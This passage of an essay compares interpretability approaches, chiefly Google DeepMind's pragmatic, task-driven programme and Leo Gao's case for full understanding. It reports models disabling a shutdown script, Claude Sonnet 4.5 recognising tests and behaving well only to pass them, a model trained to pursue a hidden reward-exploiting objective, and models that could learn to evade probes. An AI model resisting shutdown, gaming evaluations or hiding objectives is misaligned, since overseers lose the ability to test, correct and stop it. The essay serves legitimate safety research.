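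Requiring a method to work on every network limits it to what all networks have in common, such as activations, and prevents it from using what is special about each design. Attribution graphs, by contrast, rely on the way a transformer's components add their outputs to the residual stream. One could therefore argue that researchers should build the best tools they can for transformers, as long as nearly all leading models are transformers.

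That division of work is sensible, but it assumes designs will stay as similar as they are now. Some developers already mix Mamba layers with attention layers in one model, as in Jamba (2024) and Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025), and companies don't always disclose the design of their commercial models. The evidence also suggests that researchers don't have to choose between universal tools and tools for a single architecture. Most tools depend on one or two properties of a network, which several architectures may share.

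| Tool | What it needs | Results beyond standard transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Activations that researchers can average and shift | Work in Mamba and RWKV, often less strongly |
| Tuned lens | Layers that add to a running total | Works in Mamba and RWKV |
| Swapping activations | Access to a part's internal state | Works in Mamba, but can change the routing in a mixture of experts |
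| Sparse autoencoders | Activations at some layer | Find interpretable features in Mamba, a diffusion model and a DNA model |
| Reading attention patterns | Explicit weights between pairs of positions | Mamba has only a reconstructed substitute |

If researchers stated these requirements for every new tool, others could judge in advance whether it was likely to work on a new architecture. This would probably be more useful than seeking a universal method, though less ambitious.

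### Open questions beyond transformers

Barez and colleagues say that researchers have adapted several tools to other architectures "with varying success". For recurrent and state-space models, they say it is still unclear how the state stores and updates information, whether it holds features in superposition, and how to trace a cause through a long series of updates. They also say that researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of diffusion models. Some mathematical work connects transformers to state-space models and suggests that several findings about transformers may hold for neural networks in general. But researchers still have to work out which findings depend on the architecture.

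## Complete understanding or task-driven interpretability

Kästner and Crook's programme needs researchers who aim at an account of a whole network, and some of the best-known people in the field no longer do. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. A few days later, Leo Gao defended full understanding as the right goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao works at OpenAI and is the first author of the study of sparse transformers, but was giving his personal opinion.

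### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda's team say they are disappointed by progress, including their own, towards complete reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers delete one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Today's models also reason at length and use tools, and most existing methods work poorly on this behaviour. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead".

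The team see ambitious work as one bet among several, but think that most additional researchers would achieve more with a pragmatic approach. That approach starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers then choose a *proxy task* that they can measure on a current model. Success at this task should convince them that they are closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. They may also explore without a task, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. After that, they have to confirm what they found with a prediction or drop it.

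In one of the team's examples, a model solves maths problems on a computer. The instructions say that the computer will shut down when the model asks for the next problem, but the model can disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it does. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and suspected that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. So they found and tested a cause without looking inside the network. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

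### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. They now regard this as a mistake, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on tasks that other methods could also do.

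The job was to classify text by means of a model's activations h. An ordinary linear probe learns one weight for each neuron and computes the probability that the text belongs to a category:

p = s(w · h + b)

where s turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A sparse probe uses only a small set K of features from the autoencoder's dictionary, with activities f_i:

p = s(Σ_{i∈K} w_i f_i(h) + b)

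There was good reason to expect a probe that relies on a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar text than one with thousands of weights. It should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in early 2025 on requests with harmful intent. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. A probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests the dictionary had lost some relevant information.

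Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested sparse probes more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets and four kinds of difficulty: few examples, very unequal categories, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. To find out whether a researcher would gain anything from having sparse probes available, they selected the method that did best on each dataset's validation data, first from ordinary methods only and then with sparse probes included. The second selection should have scored higher on the test data if sparse probes caught something the other methods missed. It did not do so consistently, although sparse probes did best on some individual datasets.

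The researchers had hoped for the opposite result. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how early results repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage vanished once the team tried hard to find a strong alternative. This makes the finding more credible, though the two studies aren't fully independent, since Engels also co-wrote Google DeepMind's post.

Both studies concern cases where researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across features that were active only when the model had learned facts about the person or thing it was asked about. Changing these features could make the model give a made-up answer, or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. A linear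 probe couldn't have led the researchers to these features, because someone would have had to think of the category first.

There is a similar dispute about steering. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that simple prompting often controls models better than methods that change their internals. AxBench, a 2025 study, found that sparse autoencoders also did worse at steering than simpler techniques, but a later paper is titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. The results on probes are therefore firmer than those on steering.

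### A model that recognised its tests

The pragmatic side's best example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Before the release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's post, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

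Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the activations that represented the model's awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model worked. The misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent. They tried several ways of finding the direction, including sparse autoencoders. The best direction came from the difference between just two contrasting prompts, and the team didn't need to know how the model recognised tests.

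This is strong evidence that studying a model's internals can reveal something that behavioural tests miss. The rule of three assumes that tests resemble ordinary use. That assumption fails when a model recognises tests, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

The 8 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate might be higher if the model had no suspicion at all. But the direction might also carry something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused some of the failures. Lindsey's team found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone in a test scenario. The model might still have recognised the tests without saying so, or the direction that did lead to blackmail might have had another effect. Partial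 understanding was enough to expose the problem, but to distinguish these possibilities and measure it, researchers would have to know more about how the model uses the direction.

Developers describe such tests in a *system card*, a report they publish with a new model. For Sonnet 4.5, the internal evidence changed what Anthropic could conclude from a score of zero, but the company still released the model, calling it its most aligned yet. Google also reported signs that Gemini 3 Pro recognised tests, which Nanda's team found by reading transcripts from the model's training, without studying its activations. Internal evidence is therefore only one way to notice that a model recognises tests. Its special contribution with Sonnet 4.5 was to let researchers alter that recognition and see what happened.

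A method like this can also stop working without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector produces no error message when it stops having an effect. If a later model represented tests differently, its developers might subtract the old direction, see no misbehaviour and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

### An audit with a planted objective

With Sonnet 4.5, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this difficulty in 2025 by giving a language model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it. The objective was to do whatever would score highly with reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained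 it to exploit most of these flaws, and it began to exploit the rest too.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

This result, which advocates of interpretability often cite, doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. The data contained obviously suspicious documents, and ordinary semantic search worked well for finding them. A developer whose model had picked up a bad objective by accident would have no such documents to find. Nanda's team value the experiment as a proxy task because it tests whether researchers can discover a model's objective and lets them compare methods. The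 experiment would test interpretability better if one team had the weights but not the data.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao compares task-driven work to debugging a program with print statements, which display a few values as the program runs. Each one reveals very little, and a programmer can form a misleading picture from them. A proper debugger lets her inspect everything, and she often discovers that she was wrong about things she hadn't thought to question. Gao expects full understanding to help in the same way when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is waiting for a chance to deceive.

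His other argument is that advanced AI will probably differ a great deal from current models. Engineers who know why a safety measure works may be able to tell which changes would break it, but those who don't can't tell when it will stop working, much like someone who repairs software by changing settings until the fault goes away. A commenter on the post added that relying on simple signals from inside a model gives the model an incentive to hide what those signals detect. Deeper understanding should be harder to evade and better at showing what went wrong, though Barez and colleagues think models might learn to resist any published method.

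Gao also disputes that progress has been poor. The earlier circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 has more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total, and the study that found it made no attempt to explain the MLPs. The circuits in sparse transformers explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text. The earlier study averaged only over sentences for the same task.

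The comparison favours the newer work, because its authors trained their own networks to be easy to interpret. Gao mentions this and expects researchers can extend the method to existing models. He also says that neurons chosen at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. His next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which might teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

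To measure progress, Gao proposes replacing activations with ones predicted from people's explanations and checking whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. He sees this as healthy because the field has demanding measures with plenty of room for improvement, though a sceptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach.

Another reader objected that no person could hold a full account of a large model in her head, because models absorb so much detail about the world. Even if she looked up the relevant part for each question, she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidated her answer. If Gao settled for answers that were only probably right, his programme would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The objection works against certainty, but less well against Gao's debugger, since programmers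 benefit from being able to inspect any part of an operating system without holding all of it in their heads.

Even a careful account of a small network can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2024 a second team judged Chughtai and colleagues' account of group operations incomplete and proposed a different one, and that a third team later showed that both had missed something. This is a reason for caution about relying on a supposedly complete account to rule out hidden dangers, even if such corrections could be seen as normal science.

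### What proxy tasks select for

Critics of the pragmatic approach object that proxy tasks reward methods for beating the alternatives, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Suppose one method detects 95 per cent of a model's lies without explaining anything, and another detects 90 per cent but also shows which internal features distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Researchers who go by the score will drop the second method. Studying internals is also at a disadvantage because it usually takes more work than changing a prompt. Over time, a field that judged methods by score might lose the people and tools it needed to answer questions that current tasks don't cover.

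Nanda's team reply that proxy tasks such as finding a hidden objective, or predicting the effect of an intervention before carrying it out, can also measure understanding. In a project they supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason with its base model and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack and correct itself but was bad at judging when to do so. To check, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. A merely useful trick would not have helped with this task, which required a correct explanation of how the two models differed.

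So the objection applies to badly chosen tasks more than to tasks in general. It still has some force, because tasks with a simple score are easier to set up and publish. The team also warn that anyone who optimises too hard for a proxy may solve only the proxy. A lie detector that responds to phrases like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark containing such phrases, but would miss a more careful liar.

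### Doubts about the route to impact

The pragmatic approach is partly a response to an older criticism. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the reasons people had given for expecting interpretability to reduce AI risks and found almost none convincing. He doubted that it could detect deception, thought other methods could do much of what it was supposed to do, and complained that it had hardly proved useful in practice.

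Nanda's team now agree with Segerie about complete reverse-engineering, at least as a plan for the next few years. But the work on Sonnet 4.5, which came two years after he wrote, is a good answer to the complaint about usefulness because it concerned a real problem with a commercial model. It is less clear whether other methods could have done the same. Nanda's team thought better test data was the obvious alternative, but that it would be very hard to make tests realistic enough to fool such a model for long.

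Others reject the demand for a route to impact. Richard Ngo, in a comment on Google DeepMind's post, argued that nobody can identify the benefits of the most important discoveries beforehand, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to Nanda with a history of Venetian glassmaking, comparing the field today to a seventeenth-century transformation in Murano's workshops.

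Ngo's argument is a good reason for some researchers to follow their curiosity, but it can't show how many should, since most curious people don't make discoveries like Newton's. Nanda's team accept that some of the field should work this way but think too many already do, though they find it difficult to tell. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people work on the pragmatic approach.

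### Positions between the two

Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, including the pragmatic and the ambitious. They also rate how well each can handle large models and models that try to deceive the people studying them. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements.

| Orientation | What researchers do | Copes with large models | Copes with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
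| Pragmatic | Solve safety tasks on current models by any method | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Reverse-engineer the model's algorithms | Low | High |
| Developmental | Study how structures form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour through training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Use programs to find and check explanations | Medium | Low |

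Work in the two orientations concerned with training can be pragmatic, such as using a simple probe during training as an early warning, or ambitious, such as looking for a theory of why a circuit forms. Some of this work tries to prevent problems instead of finding them later. For example, developers can remove dangerous information from the training data, so that anyone trying to restore it has to retrain the model for much longer.

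Introspective methods are the easiest to use, since anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer. But models often produce plausible explanations that don't match their computations, and Barez and colleagues say that a model's own report can never establish that it has no hidden objective. They recommend treating such reports as hypotheses and testing them by intervention. If a model's report cites a piece of information as the reason for its answer, changing the internal representation of that information should change the answer.

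In some automated methods, a language model investigates another model and chooses which tools to use. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, these oracles have so far not clearly helped automated investigators, which can also work by prompting the model and observing its answers. This supports Nanda's advice to try simple methods first.

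The ambitious side gets the highest rating for deception, which fits Gao's argument. However, Barez and colleagues also warn against claims based on partial coverage. If researchers have examined 30 per cent of a model's computations and found no circuit for deception, one may still exist in the other 70 per cent. Full understanding would solve this problem, but an incomplete attempt might make people overconfident.

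### A return to divide-and-conquer?

Nanda's team choose a method for each problem and don't try to combine the results into a single account of the model. Kästner and Crook criticise explainable AI for much the same thing. The direction that represents tests in Sonnet 4.5 doesn't explain why the model refuses a request, any more than a saliency map for one photograph explains the next. Some pragmatic work doesn't involve the model's internals, and the team say their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

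But the comparison is limited, because a case-specific explanation concerns one output, whereas researchers can apply a probe or a steering vector to any prompt. They can also change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, which is how mechanistic researchers test causes. The work on Sonnet 4.5 even helped researchers anticipate how the model would behave outside its tests, which Kästner and Crook consider most important. It did this without an account of the model's overall organisation. The example therefore supports their view that people sometimes have to look inside a network, but weakens their view that people need to explain the network as a whole.

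Pragmatic researchers do coordinate through shared proxy tasks, which let different teams compare their methods and check one another's claims. Kästner and Crook ask for common standards of this kind. But the pragmatic researchers have no plan for fitting their findings together. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised the possibility that this can't be done. Researchers might have a good mechanistic explanation for every region of a model's inputs and still have none that holds for all of them. In that case, a well-organised collection of partial explanations would be the best anyone could achieve.

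### Results that would count against each side

Gao's interpretable GPT-1 is a useful test of the ambitious programme. The programme would look unrealistic if researchers were still far from that goal after several years of serious work, or if the circuits for harder behaviours became too large to describe. His case would be weaker still if they succeeded but could not use their account to foresee failures that less demanding methods missed, because that would undermine the reason for wanting full understanding, not just show that it was too difficult.

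The pragmatic programme would be in trouble if methods that did well on proxy tasks kept failing on the next generation of models. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post expects this to happen to a popular technique for extracting secrets from a model, in which researchers write the first words of its answer. The technique works on models that don't detect the inserted words, and more capable models may detect them. Because the team expect to replace their methods, a few such failures would matter much less than failures that nobody noticed.

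Researchers could also compare the two approaches directly with a stricter version of Anthropic's auditing game. They would plant an objective in a small model, train the model to evade known probes and steering vectors, and withhold the training data from all the teams. One team would work from detailed circuits, and the others would use any quicker methods they liked. If only the first team found the objective, it would be hard to argue that partial understanding is enough. If the others found it just as often and in less time, Gao would have to explain why the extra work was useful.
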